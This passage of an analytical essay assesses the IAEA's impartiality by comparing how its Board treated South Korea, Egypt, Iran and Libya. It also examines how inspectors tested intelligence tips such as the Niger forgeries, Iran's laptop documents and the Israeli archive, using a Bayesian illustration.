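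Baghaei made a better argument in November. He said that Grossi had confused formal legal status with institutional responsibility and impartiality. Citing the 1995 resolution, he argued that Israel's refusal to join could not permanently shield it from demands that it do so. He suggested that an agency could enforce the rules on its members with perfect consistency and still not be impartial if it kept silent about a nuclear-armed state outside those rules.

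Grossi was talking about whether the agency applies the law consistently to states that have accepted it, while Baghaei was asking whether the law's scope is fair. Evidence on one question does little to settle the other, which is probably why the argument has changed little in decades.

Iran and the Arab states have a strong case on scope. The rules put a heavier burden on countries that signed the NPT than on Israel, which did not, and the treaty's members have said for thirty years that this should change. The usual defence is that members get help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for inspections. But the NAM has complained repeatedly that Israeli scientists have access to the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-weapon state. If so, Israel has had some of that benefit without the inspections.

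It is less clear what Iran thinks Grossi could do about Israel's absence from the treaty. He can ask Israel to join and speak about its absence more often. His predecessor visited Israel in 2010 after the General Conference told him to pursue the matter. Grossi cannot make Israel join, and he has no authority over the governments that might persuade it to.

The treaty's unfair scope also does not excuse a member that breaks it. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Grossi also said, on the day of the exchange, that Iran had given the agency no information about its declared nuclear material, and no access to it, since the war of June 2025. Iran's deputy ambassador to the UN says in Tehran Times' *Iran slams US-Israeli attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities, condemns double standards* that inspections cannot resume without guarantees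 against further attack. That argument, whatever its merits, does not depend on Israel being outside the NPT.

Baghaei made another comparison, which Grossi's reply does not cover. He said Grossi had used the words "I condemn" about violence at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, but when the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, had said only that such facilities should not be attacked. Both Iran and Ukraine belong to the NPT, so Israel's legal status cannot explain a difference in tone. Diplomatic caution towards powerful members, which is what Iran is complaining about, might explain it.

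### South Korea, Egypt and Iran

A fairer test of the agency's impartiality is to compare countries that signed the same kind of agreement and then failed to report nuclear work. The Board of Governors considered three such cases within a few years and found only Iran in non-compliance.

South Korea told the agency in August 2004 that scientists at a government institute had used lasers to enrich uranium four years earlier. They had made about 200 milligrams, far too little for a weapon, but some of it was enriched to 77 percent, close to weapons grade. Researchers had also separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982. The government said it had not authorised the work. It came forward when its Additional Protocol obliged it to declare more, but in the two preceding years it had refused to let inspectors visit facilities connected with the laser work.

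The Board expressed serious concern in November 2004. It noted that the quantities were small and that South Korea was cooperating, and took no further action.

Egypt's case began with papers its own researchers had published. Agency staff compared these with what Egypt had declared and found gaps. In February 2005 ElBaradei reported that Egypt had failed to declare some uranium and some small experiments irradiating uranium and thorium. Inspectors found no sign that Egypt had separated plutonium. Egypt cooperated and corrected its records, and again the Board made no finding.

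Iran had done much more, and for longer. ElBaradei reported in November 2003 that it had hidden centrifuge enrichment work for 18 years. It had imported almost two tonnes of uranium in 1991 without telling the agency, and had tested centrifuges with uranium at a workshop in Tehran. When inspectors asked to take samples there in 2003, Iran made them wait for months and renovated the workshop in the meantime. It was also building an enrichment plant at Natanz designed for tens of thousands of centrifuges.

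Iran's case is the most serious in scale, since neither South Korea nor Egypt was building anything comparable. Iran also concealed its work more actively, although South Korea's earlier refusals make its own record less clean than its supporters tended to suggest. Cooperation is harder to compare. Iran opened many sites after October 2003 and applied the Additional Protocol for about two years, but it repeatedly changed its story when inspectors produced new evidence. These differences justify treating Iran more severely, so it is wrong to claim that the Board punished Iran for what it forgave in others.

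They do not explain as well why the Board made no finding on South Korea and Egypt. Failing to report nuclear material is a breach whatever the amount, though the amount might reasonably affect the penalty more than the verdict. In 1992, Romania's new government revealed that its communist predecessor had secretly separated a fraction of a gram of plutonium. The Board treated this as non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council for information only. It could have done the same with South Korea, whose scientists had also separated less than a gram.

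The timing of the finding against Iran also suggests that the Board was not simply applying the law. The main breaches were known by November 2003, but the Board did not declare non-compliance until September 2005, a delay that worked in Iran's favour. The declaration came a month after Iran resumed uranium processing, which it had agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend. That suspension was a voluntary political commitment, and breaking it did not breach the safeguards agreement.

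It is difficult to tell from these cases alone whether favouritism played a part. South Korea was an American ally and Egypt received large amounts of American aid, but both had also committed only small violations and cooperated once the agency confronted them. The Board may have been lenient for either reason. Egypt was also a leading member of the NAM and the most persistent critic of Israel's exemption, so the leniency did not go only to the West's diplomatic supporters. A better test would be how the Board treated a small, quickly corrected violation by a country on bad terms with Washington, or a large one that an American partner resisted correcting. The Board had no agreed definition of non-compliance to apply, so it did not have to say which considerations decided the matter, and suspicious governments could assume that favouritism had.

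## How inspectors test whether a tip is true

Governments accused on the basis of foreign intelligence usually reply that it was forged. North Korea said this in 1993, and Iran has said it since at least 2008. The IAEA's standard answer is that it takes no information at face value. *IAEA Verification Activities* (2020), an article by Maslov and Ustinov, two Russian diplomats in Vienna, reports that Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general from 2009 to 2019, repeated this answer in 2018, when Israel accused him of failing to act on Israeli documents. The agency's handling of three sets of documents, one about Iraq and two about Iran, gives some indication of how true that answer is.

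### From a tip to a finding

A tip usually arrives informally. Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, both former agency officials, say that a government gives papers or computer files to the head of the safeguards department or to an assistant in the director general's office, or invites agency officials to a closed briefing at its embassy. Their account is quoted in *Rauf and Kelley on the PMD Report and the IAEA Intel Problem*, a post on the blog Arms Control Law.

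If the tip is a document, analysts first check whether it is genuine. They examine its letterhead, dates, signatures, classification marks and language, and ask who has held it since it was written. In 1995 the agency received papers from the *Sunday Times* that seemed to show Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The markings and dates were in the wrong format and the author's first language was evidently not Arabic, Kelley recalls in an article republished by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Inspections later that year confirmed that Iraq had not restarted the programme.

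Checks like these catch careless forgers. Iran had a fair point when it told the agency in 2008 that anyone forging a document would use real names to make it convincing and consistent. Inconsistencies are good evidence that a document is fake, but a competent forger would aim for consistency, so finding it is much weaker evidence that the document is real.

The analysts also compare the tip with what the agency already has, such as the state's declarations, earlier inspection results and satellite images. If a discrepancy remains, the agency writes to the state for an explanation. The state may have an innocent one, and even a false answer gives inspectors something else to check.

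The agency can then ask to visit. In a country that applies the Additional Protocol, inspectors can visit places the state has not declared at short notice, which is called complementary access. They wipe surfaces with swabs, and laboratories search the swabs for particles too small to see. The mix of isotopes in a particle can show whether someone enriched the uranium or put it in a reactor. Since uranium also occurs naturally in soil and rock, the laboratories look for particles "of anthropogenic origin", meaning that people have processed the material.

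The director general then reports the results to the Board.

### How much a tip should count

Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should change an inspector's mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 sites look alike to the agency and 50 of them (5 percent) hide a violation. The agency receives tips on 50 percent of the guilty sites and 10 percent of the innocent ones, so a tip is five times as likely if there is a violation. It then has 25 true tips and 95 false ones. A site with a tip against it therefore has a 25 in 120 chance of hiding a violation, or about 21 percent.

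Inspectors now take samples at all 120 sites. The chance of a positive sample is 80 percent at a site with a violation and 2 percent at a site without one, so 20 sites with violations and about 2 without them test positive. A site with both a tip and a positive sample has about a 91 percent chance of having a violation.

In general,

The odds of a violation after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by the chance of the evidence if there is a violation and divided by the chance of it if there is none.

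The same formula gives the other results in this table.

| Evidence about a site | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|
| None yet | 5% |
| One tip | 21% |
| One tip, then a positive sample | 91% |
| One tip, then a negative sample | 5% |
| Three independent tips | 87% |
| Three tips that all repeat one source | 21% |
| One tip from a hostile government that often sends false ones | 6% |
| The same hostile tip, then a positive sample | 72% |

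In this example, the tip is most useful for choosing where to take samples. An agency that reached a verdict from the tip alone would be wrong about four times out of five. A negative sample returns the probability of a violation to what it was before the tip, which is why the Belfer Center could argue that a falsely accused state should welcome inspectors.

The rows about three tips show why a tip's origin matters. Three governments that each learned of a violation independently make a strong case. But suppose a forger fools one intelligence service, which shares the document with two allies, and all three governments pass it to Vienna. The second and third copies would have arrived whether or not the document was true, so they add no evidence. An agency that mistook them for independent tips would put the chance of a violation at 87 percent when it was really 21 percent. This mistake is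 easy to make because intelligence services trade reports and often hide where they got them.

I have assumed a 40 percent chance that the hostile government would send the tip even if the site were innocent, which makes the tip almost worthless as evidence. A positive sample still raises the probability that the tip is true to 72 percent. An accused state has good reason to discount its enemy's word, but the source of the tip does not weaken the evidence from uranium found on a swab.

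### Iraq: forged papers and aluminium tubes

Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States claimed publicly that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa and was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA tested both claims.

The evidence for the uranium claim was mainly documents about a sale by Niger. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American intelligence estimate cited reports of a deal for up to 500 tons of uranium concentrate, although the State Department's own intelligence bureau called such claims "highly dubious". President Bush used the allegation in his State of the Union address in January 2003. The IAEA received the papers only in February. *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a declassified CIA memo, states that the United States handed them over at the IAEA's request and had expressed concern about whether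 they were genuine.

The agency obtained correspondence from Niger's government and compared its format, contents and signatures with those of the papers, VOA reported. One forged letter from October 2000 bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989, according to *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* by Leading to War, a site critical of the case for the invasion. An American commission later also listed misspelled words and incorrect official titles, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Niger Uranium, Some Background II* (2005).

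ElBaradei told the UN Security Council on 7 March that the documents were not authentic. Four days later, CIA analysts wrote that they did not dispute this. ElBaradei had also said that "a number of states" gave the IAEA documents about the sale, so anyone counting governments would have thought there were several sources. He said the reports of the sale were based on the fakes.

Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, told CNN in September 2002 that the tubes were really suited only to nuclear work, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a Washington research group. Iraq gave the IAEA documents about its attempts to buy the tubes, and the agency also carried out an inspection, ElBaradei said in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003). He told the Council in March that extensive investigation had shown the tubes to be unsuitable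 for centrifuges, The Independent reported. Kelley, who was on the agency's Iraq team, writes that they were for rockets.

According to the United Nations, ElBaradei had found no evidence after three months of inspections that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. The Arms Control Association reported that a commission appointed by Bush later concluded that American intelligence had been "dead wrong" in almost all its pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons.

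The IAEA tested a tip from its most powerful member, at a time when that member badly wanted it to be true, and publicly rejected it. This is the best evidence that the agency does not simply endorse what powerful members tell it. The result was less reassuring for developing countries, because the member went to war anyway, and an inspectorate cannot make a government accept that its tip was false.

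Kelley also thinks the agency was too polite. He would have called the Niger papers "blatant and amateurish forgeries", and he regrets that the agency never published the engineering details about the tubes. In his view, ElBaradei was trapped because telling the whole story meant insulting a country that paid a quarter of the agency's budget. This is one insider's reading of another man's motives, but it points to a bias that checking documents cannot remove, since the agency may reject a false tip and still understate how bad it was.

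### Iran: the laptop documents

A file on Iran that the agency called the "alleged studies" was much harder to test. By most accounts the documents came from a laptop smuggled out of Iran, and the United States began showing them to the agency in 2005. They concerned uranium conversion, high-explosives tests, and changes to a missile so that it could carry what looked like a nuclear warhead.

Iran replied in 2008 that the documents were inconsistent, did not look like normal Iranian paperwork and lacked classification seals. It also complained that it had not received the originals. Gareth Porter, an American journalist, argued in *Manufactured Crisis* (2014) that the documents were forgeries, probably Israeli. One of his main points is that the drawings showed an old design for the missile's nose cone that Iran was already replacing. This is odd, but I don't think it proves forgery, since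 a secretive project might have been working from an outdated drawing.

Unlike the Niger papers, the laptop documents mostly described research, calculations and tests, which leave little for inspectors to visit years later. So the agency had to check whether the documents were consistent with other information.

Amano set out the agency's case in a long annex to his November 2011 report on Iran. The agency said it had drawn on information from more than ten member states, its own work, and what Iran had told it. Hibbs (2011) writes in *Atomic Dreams* that agency officials still remembered the Iraq affair keenly, so they began by explaining that they had vetted the records thoroughly and used several sources wherever possible. They had become increasingly confident that the information was genuine.

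Information from ten governments is stronger evidence than a single laptop, but outsiders cannot tell how much stronger, because the agency did not identify most of the states or say how they had learned what they knew. The governments might have had ten separate sources, or they might have shared as few as two.

Kelley gives an example of how a claim can seem to have more sources than it does. The 2011 report included a claim from unnamed member states that Iran had installed a large steel chamber for explosive tests at Parchin, a military site. A drawing supposedly based on an eyewitness account later appeared in the press. Kelley argues in *Cutting Through the Fog on 'Possible Military Dimensions' to Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) that an artist had copied it from a blurry photograph in a book by a Russian scientist. The photograph showed a smaller chamber resting on wooden timbers,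 and the artist had apparently mistaken a timber for a steel fin and added three more. The chamber dimensions the eyewitness gave also matched those in the book almost to the centimetre.

If Kelley is right, the drawing and the witness's account both came from the book. The matching dimensions don't prove this, because a chamber built to the Russian's design would have had them too. They do give it some support, since few witnesses remember the size of a large steel object to the nearest centimetre. Other analysts still dispute Kelley's view and treat the chamber as real.

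His broader criticism was that little of the report's evidence was dated after 2003. He accepted that Iran had once had a nuclear weapons programme, and American intelligence agencies had concluded in 2007 that Iran halted it in late 2003. The question in 2011 was whether Iran had restarted it. Kelley counted only three later items, two of which the report attributed to unidentified member states. The third concerned a device for producing a burst of neutrons to start a nuclear explosion, and reminded him of a two-page paper that ElBaradei had rejected in 2009. That paper had no date, markings or known chain of custody, and someone seemed to have typed it with Arabic rather than Persian software. Kelley did not know whether the 2011 claim used the same source, but he thought Amano should have mentioned the earlier doubts.

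The agency issued its final assessment in December 2015, a few months after Iran and six powers agreed a deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme. It concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. None of this had gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills, it found. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009. The Board then closed its consideration of the matter.

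Both sides could claim some support from this assessment. The agency stood by the central allegation that Iran had once worked on a weapon, which Kelley had never denied, but it did not support the more alarming idea that a programme was active in 2011. It also gave outsiders no way to determine whether the laptop documents were authentic. When Rauf and Kelley reviewed the assessment, they complained that the process was not transparent.

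### Iran: the archive and the uranium

On 30 April 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, announced that Israeli agents had taken half a ton of secret nuclear documents from Tehran. Israel shared them with the IAEA. The documents agreed with much of the earlier file, but this could not persuade anyone who suspected, as Porter did, that Israel had forged the laptop papers, because both tips might have come from the same source. Unlike the laptop papers, the archive described places where people had handled uranium, and inspectors could visit them.

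The inspectors did not go at once. In September Netanyahu complained at the UN that months had passed without the agency inspecting a single new site, and he publicly identified a warehouse in Tehran's Turquzabad district. Amano answered that the agency sent inspectors only when necessary and assessed all information itself. Such public pressure is awkward for an inspectorate because a quick visit looks like obedience, but it may lose evidence by waiting. Commercial satellite images from early November onward showed people scraping and landscaping the ground at Turquzabad.

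Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad in February 2019 and visited two more places, Varamin and "Marivan", in 2020. They found processed uranium at all three, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2025). The agency did not name Israel as its source, but Iran and most outside analysts assume the investigation started with Israeli information.

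| Site | What the agency thinks happened there | What its own samples showed |
|---|---|---|
| Varamin | A pilot plant processed uranium ore from 1999 to 2003 | Processed uranium, consistent with conversion work |
| Turquzabad | Iran stored nuclear material or contaminated equipment | Several kinds of uranium, including some low-enriched |
| "Marivan" | Iran ran explosive tests in preparation for using neutron detectors | Depleted uranium, which Iran later gave a possible explanation for |
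| Lavisan-Shian | Iran drilled and processed a disc of uranium metal | No samples in this investigation |

Iran had levelled Lavisan-Shian in 2003 and 2004, so the agency decided that another visit would have no value and left the site out of the sampling. With the earlier numbers, if demolition cut the chance of detecting a real violation from 80 percent to 20, a negative sample would lower the probability of a violation only from 21 percent to about 18.

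The agency also had evidence from its own accounting. In the 1990s Iran had made uranium metal in a Tehran laboratory, and in 2022 inspectors watched workers dissolve what was left. They later concluded that some uranium from these experiments was missing and that measurement errors could not explain it. According to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), the agency suspected that metal from the laboratory had gone to Lavisan-Shian. Iran rejected the calculation, saying that the material had been under agency seals since 2003 and that inspectors had repeatedly accepted its accounts.

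In November 2024 the Board accepted a proposal by Britain, France, Germany and the United States to ask Grossi for a comprehensive assessment. In his report of 31 May 2025, he concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran ran until the early 2000s (Reuters, *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material*, 2025). He also reported no credible indications that such a programme was continuing.

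Albright and colleagues, who take a hard line on Iran, complain that the report left out most of the archive's roughly fifteen other major sites. I think this somewhat supports the agency, because it had the whole archive but reported mostly on places where it had done some checking of its own.

In the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran said that the documents and photographs were Israeli fabrications, that Varamin had produced sodium sulphate, and that Turquzabad was an ordinary industrial area where people stored detergents, food and scrap metal. It also disputed the agency's claim that containers had moved from Varamin to Turquzabad, saying it relied on one poor-quality satellite image. In an earlier note, published as IRNA's *Iran releases note on Grossi's reports to IAEA Board of Governors* (2024), Iran had pointed out that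 thousands of similar containers move around the country. This seems a reasonable criticism of the link between the two sites, though the agency says its samples also support that link.

Iran attributes the uranium itself to sabotage. This claim is more serious than the claim of forgery because, if true, it would cast doubt on the samples as well as the documents. In the earlier example, only 2 percent of innocent sites tested positive. If there were a 20 percent chance that an enemy had contaminated an innocent site before reporting it, the probability of guilt after a tip and a positive sample would fall from 91 percent to 51 percent. The idea is not absurd, since Israeli agents had broken into a guarded storage site in Tehran and taken half a ton of paper.

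There are good reasons to doubt the sabotage claim. A saboteur would have had to plant several different kinds of uranium at Turquzabad and a type at Varamin that matched the plant described in the documents. Sabotage also does not explain why uranium is missing from the laboratory's accounts, why the containers left Turquzabad in 2018, or why Iran promised to tell the agency where they had gone and then did not. Iran says that workers dismantled all the containers on the spot, and that its security services have found further clues pointing to sabotage. The agency considered the information it had received insufficient. Iran could strengthen its case considerably by producing the remains of the containers for sampling.

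On 12 June 2025 a divided Board found Iran in non-compliance. Its resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), has the same title as Grossi's February report. The Board based the finding on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared places. It separately found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and it did not cite the archive among its grounds.

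As with North Korea in 1993, the state's formal breach was failing to answer questions that a foreign government had helped the agency ask. The agency had a stronger position this time because it had uranium from the undeclared sites.

### Which objections survive the samples

Inspectors used the archive to decide where to look, but the uranium they found at Varamin and Turquzabad would be real even if every page of the archive were false. The objection that the evidence is fabricated therefore does not answer the claim that undeclared uranium was at those sites. To rebut that claim, Iran has to show that someone planted the uranium, and so far it has not.

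The same goes for its argument that the agency may not use information from an enemy outside the NPT. The source's hostility is a reason to discount the tip, but the tip hardly matters once the agency has its own samples. Maslov and Ustinov write that third-party intelligence was the basis for almost all the Board's non-compliance decisions. This seems to me to confuse how an investigation began with what it found, and Romania's case did not begin with a tip.

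Iran has a stronger case against claims that the agency bases mostly on documents. A swab can show that uranium was present, and sometimes how it had been processed, but not who ordered the work or why. The agency's claims about the uranium disc at Lavisan-Shian and the purpose of the explosive tests at Marivan still depend heavily on papers and photographs that outsiders cannot authenticate. The agency may well be right about both, but a reader who does not trust Israel cannot independently confirm them. Presenting these claims beside laboratory results in a single report can make both look equally well supported.

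The complaint about reopening old files is partly right too. The Board closed the matter in 2015, and in 2025 the agency described Lavisan-Shian and Marivan at length after saying that its questions about them were no longer outstanding. But closing a file did not cancel Iran's duty to declare its nuclear material, and the samples from Turquzabad and Varamin were new. In *Iran response to IAEA Board report* (2025), a former safeguards official rejects as unjustified the accusation that his old department had become political, but says that some of Iran's points "ring true".

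By June 2026 the Board had a complaint against Iran that did not depend on a tip. It said in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that for a year the agency had been unable to verify uranium that Iran itself had declared, some of it highly enriched. Whatever the reasons for Iran's refusal, alleging that intelligence was forged does not answer this complaint.

None of these results bears on the charge that states supply intelligence selectively. Nobody has given the agency half a ton of secret nuclear papers from a close American partner, so there are no samples to compare with those from Iran.

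Governments that supply false tips still face few consequences. Iran told the Board in 2013 that there was no accountability or compensation when an allegation proved baseless. The agency rejected the Niger papers, but its rules imposed no penalty on the governments that had passed them on. A state that the agency clears will still have had to open its sites and answer questions for months while under suspicion. Good laboratory work can shorten this process, but it can't stop a government from sending another tip to make trouble for a rival.

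## Libya and the Khan network: findings that were broadly accepted

In December 2003 Libya gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme that American and British intelligence had uncovered and the IAEA had missed. Libya belonged to the NAM, and its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had been at odds with both governments for decades, but he did not call the evidence a forgery. The IAEA's Board found Libya in breach of its safeguards agreement and praised it in the same resolution.

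### Watching the network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a national hero in Pakistan for his part in building its nuclear bomb, also ran a private network that sold the technology abroad. His customers included Libya, North Korea and Iran.

American and British intelligence spent years getting inside the Khan network. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey 2017) quotes a speech in which George Tenet, the CIA's director, said the agencies had traced its front companies, finances and factories on three continents. Tobey served on President Bush's National Security Council staff, interviewed nine former American, British and IAEA officials, and published the article in the CIA's journal, so he is well informed but likely to give intelligence plenty of credit.

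Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official until 2001, says in the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* that the United States could have stopped the network it knew about at any time, but "the case for waiting prevailed". Early arrests would have exposed the sources and left hidden parts of the network to recover. But Khan kept delivering while intelligence agencies watched. The Carnegie Endowment reported that ElBaradei heard about Libya's programme only shortly before the public did.

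Washington dealt privately with Pakistan, a partner since 2001. On 25 September 2003 Tenet went to President Pervez Musharraf's hotel suite in New York and showed him Pakistani nuclear blueprints that the CIA had stolen from Khan. This fits Carnegie and Carson's account of how governments treat allies. Pakistan had also never joined the NPT, so the IAEA's Board had few grounds to charge it with a violation.

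### The secret talks and the BBC China

In March 2003, as the Iraq war began, Libya's intelligence chief and one of Gaddafi's sons told British intelligence that they wanted to "clear the air" about their weapons programmes. American and British officers met Libyan officials in Europe three times by August, and met Gaddafi in September. According to Tobey, the Libyans kept asking for concessions and resisted inspection.

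Libya's orders kept arriving during the talks. In the autumn, American and British agents learned that a German ship, the BBC China, was taking centrifuge parts to Libya. They told the German authorities, and a US Navy ship escorted the BBC China to port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. On 3 October, officials in Taranto, Italy, removed five containers holding thousands of parts, which the ship's papers listed as used machine parts. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* notes that this was the fourth shipment from one Malaysian factory, so the network had presumably delivered others already.

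Four days later a British officer put the evidence to the Libyans, who replied that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment. They then let in American and British experts, but still hid a good deal from them in October. In December, after seeing more evidence, they admitted to a nuclear weapons programme and 25 tons of mustard agent. The two sides argued in London for much of 16 December over how explicit a public statement had to be, and Libya's foreign minister made the announcement on the 19th.

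The seizure cannot have caused the first approach, which came six months earlier. The Carnegie Endowment gives more credit to decades of sanctions, which Libya had been trying to escape since the late 1990s. But the seizure probably ended any hope of confessing to only part of the programme, because the Libyans could no longer tell how much the other side knew.

### The IAEA arrives late

Libya briefed ElBaradei on 20 December, the day after the announcement. By then, American and British experts had spent about three weeks in the country.

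The IAEA had missed more than twenty years of undeclared work in Libya, despite receiving a hint. In 1982 Libya asked the agency for help producing uranium fluorides, a family of compounds that includes the gas used in centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004). The agency did not help with that, but ran a small training project in fluoride chemistry in 1985. The request need not have looked suspicious, because Libya was openly planning a nuclear power industry at the time.

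The United States, Britain and the IAEA then quarrelled over who should take charge. American officials argued that their talks with Gaddafi had produced his decision, while the IAEA said that its treaty mandate put it in the lead. The Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over UN role in Libya* (2004) reported that the Americans and British left the agency out of a January meeting with the Libyans in London. A source told the newspaper that other countries doing their own verification would be "tampering with the forensics".

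That objection was serious because, if the United States had flown the equipment home before the agency saw it, other governments would have had to take the accuser's word.

The three parties agreed on 19 January 2004 that the agency would establish what Libya had and that American and British teams would then remove it, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Agreement reached on dismantling nuke program* (2004). One diplomat told the paper that the Americans and British would in effect still run their own investigations. All the centrifuge equipment had gone to the United States by early March, some of it under IAEA seal, and the agency could still examine it there.

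### What Libya had bought

Libya had bought most of its programme from abroad. From 1997 it received 20 complete centrifuges of an older type, the L-1, and most of the parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two of the more advanced L-2 model, and it later ordered 10,000. It also bought about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. In late 2001 or early 2002 the Khan network supplied documents on designing and building a nuclear weapon.

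The IAEA's closing report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), grades how well the agency could check Libya's account. "Consistent" means that a statement agrees with everything the agency knows. The weaker "not inconsistent" means that nothing credible contradicts the statement, but the agency has too little information to confirm it.

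| What Libya said | What the agency checked | Its conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| It imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate | Producers' papers, a full count of the drums, random samples | Consistent |
| It received many L-2 parts but no more complete machines | The equipment, payment and shipping records, interviews | Consistent |
| Traces of enriched uranium came from foreign equipment | Centrifuge parts from Pakistan, other samples | Consistent |
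| It never built a working centrifuge in the 1980s | Leftover parts, samples, interviews, a few documents | Not inconsistent |
| It never acted on the weapon documents | Visits to workshops and institutes, interviews | Not inconsistent |

Physical access let inspectors check Libya's ore concentrate directly. Libya spent months rearranging the drums so that inspectors could reach them. According to the IAEA's August 2004 report, the inspectors counted 6,367 drums, exactly the number declared, and tested 160 chosen at random. If 2 percent of the drums had contained something else, this sample would have had about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. Sampling cannot reveal drums hidden elsewhere, but the producers' papers confirmed the total.

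Inspectors also found traces of enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched, on centrifuge equipment, which was potentially much more damaging. Either Libya had secretly enriched uranium or the equipment was already contaminated when it arrived. In August 2004 the agency had only samples that the supplying country's own authorities had taken, and it asked to take its own. In May 2005 Pakistan handed over centrifuge parts for the agency's laboratory to sample. The results supported Libya's explanation that the equipment had arrived contaminated, so evidence from another government helped the accused state.

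The agency had less success verifying Libya's account of the weapon documents. Libya said it had received no others, a claim the agency called "practically impossible" to prove or disprove. Libya also said it had not assessed whether the documents were useful, which the agency called surprising given how much Libya was spending on enrichment. The agency found no sign of work on a weapon, but this is weaker evidence than a physical count of drums.

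As of 2008, the agency also could not trace the uranium hexafluoride. News reports had said that North Korea supplied it, which Libya denied, according to Business Recorder. The agency compared the impurities with its databases but found no match. The accusation against North Korea remained unproven even though Libya, the buyer, was cooperating.

During the quarrel over who should lead, the two sides also disagreed about how close Libya was to a bomb. The IAEA said Libya was nowhere near one, while the United States and Britain said it was further along than the agency realised. The agency was right about what Libya could do in 2003, since Libya had no rotating parts for its new L-2 centrifuges and had never operated its uranium conversion plant. But Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges supports the American and British view that this was a serious attempt to build a bomb.

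### Non-compliance, with praise

On 10 March 2004 the Board found that Libya's past failures constituted non-compliance. Its resolution, reproduced in Annan's *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2004), commended Libya for correcting those failures. The Board reported the non-compliance to the Security Council "for information purposes only".

The UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2004), issued on 22 April, welcomed Libya's decision and imposed no measures. Such statements need the agreement of all fifteen Council members, which at the time included Pakistan, whose scientist had supplied Libya.

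Libya's breach was far worse than South Korea's or Egypt's, and Libya confirmed that it had wanted nuclear weapons. The Board seems to have been lenient as a reward for Libya's cooperation, as it had been with Romania in 1992. But the United States and Britain, which had supplied the intelligence, also wanted to show that states would benefit from disarming, so the Board's leniency suited them. It is unclear from the resolution which consideration mattered more.

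### Why few governments objected

Libya's admission was probably the most important reason the findings were broadly accepted. Other developing countries could hardly defend a member of their movement against charges it accepted. An inspectorate cannot arrange such an admission, and the IAEA had no part in the talks that produced this one. Gaddafi also admitted to his own programme, which is much rarer than a new government admitting to what its predecessor did, as happened in Romania and Syria.

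A state's admissions also need checking. Libya's first, four-page account omitted its dealings with Khan before 1995, which began with a meeting in January 1984. In 2007, members of the network told the agency about these earlier contacts, and Libya then supplied details. Western intelligence had gaps too. The officials who seized the BBC China's cargo overlooked another container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya in March 2004. The agency learned of it from Libya.

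The hardware made the findings hard to dispute, because anyone who doubted a CIA briefing could compare it with what the IAEA had found in the crates. An inspectorate can help bring this about by insisting, as the IAEA did, on examining and sealing equipment before anyone removes it. But it was lucky that Libya had bought machines and left many of them in their boxes.

The agency also had information from several countries. The 2008 report lists thirteen countries where companies or other entities had made or shipped parts for the L-2 order, including Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Turkey. Malaysian police issued their own findings on 20 February 2004, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Busting the Khan Network*. A raid near Johannesburg uncovered a system for running 1,000 of Libya's centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found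 in Nuclear Network*.

These countries could provide their own evidence rather than just repeat an American tip. The tip may have told them where to look, but their companies' invoices and shipping papers would have existed without it. Several of them were NAM members, including Malaysia, which chaired the Movement at the time. They had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed them, although Pakistan had a reason to put all the blame on Khan.

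An inspectorate can ask for this kind of help, and the Board's resolution urged other countries to provide it. The inspectors were also lucky that Khan's network was a business with suppliers, customers and middlemen, some of whom were willing to talk. A state that built everything at home would leave fewer foreign records.

Finally, accepting the findings did Libya and its friends very little harm. The Arms Control Association reported that the Security Council had lifted its sanctions in September 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility for bombing two airliners in the 1980s. The Board, unlike the inspectors, could promise not to seek new penalties. The inspectors also could not offer what Gaddafi most wanted, an end to American sanctions. Washington lifted most of those during 2004.

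All four conditions were present in Libya, so how much each contributed cannot be determined from this case alone. Iran's case suggests that hardware and foreign records were not enough for broad acceptance. Iran had bought from the same network, and inspectors could examine its centrifuges too. But it denied wanting weapons and faced possible sanctions, and the dispute has lasted more than twenty years.

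### Khan's silence and Gaddafi's fall

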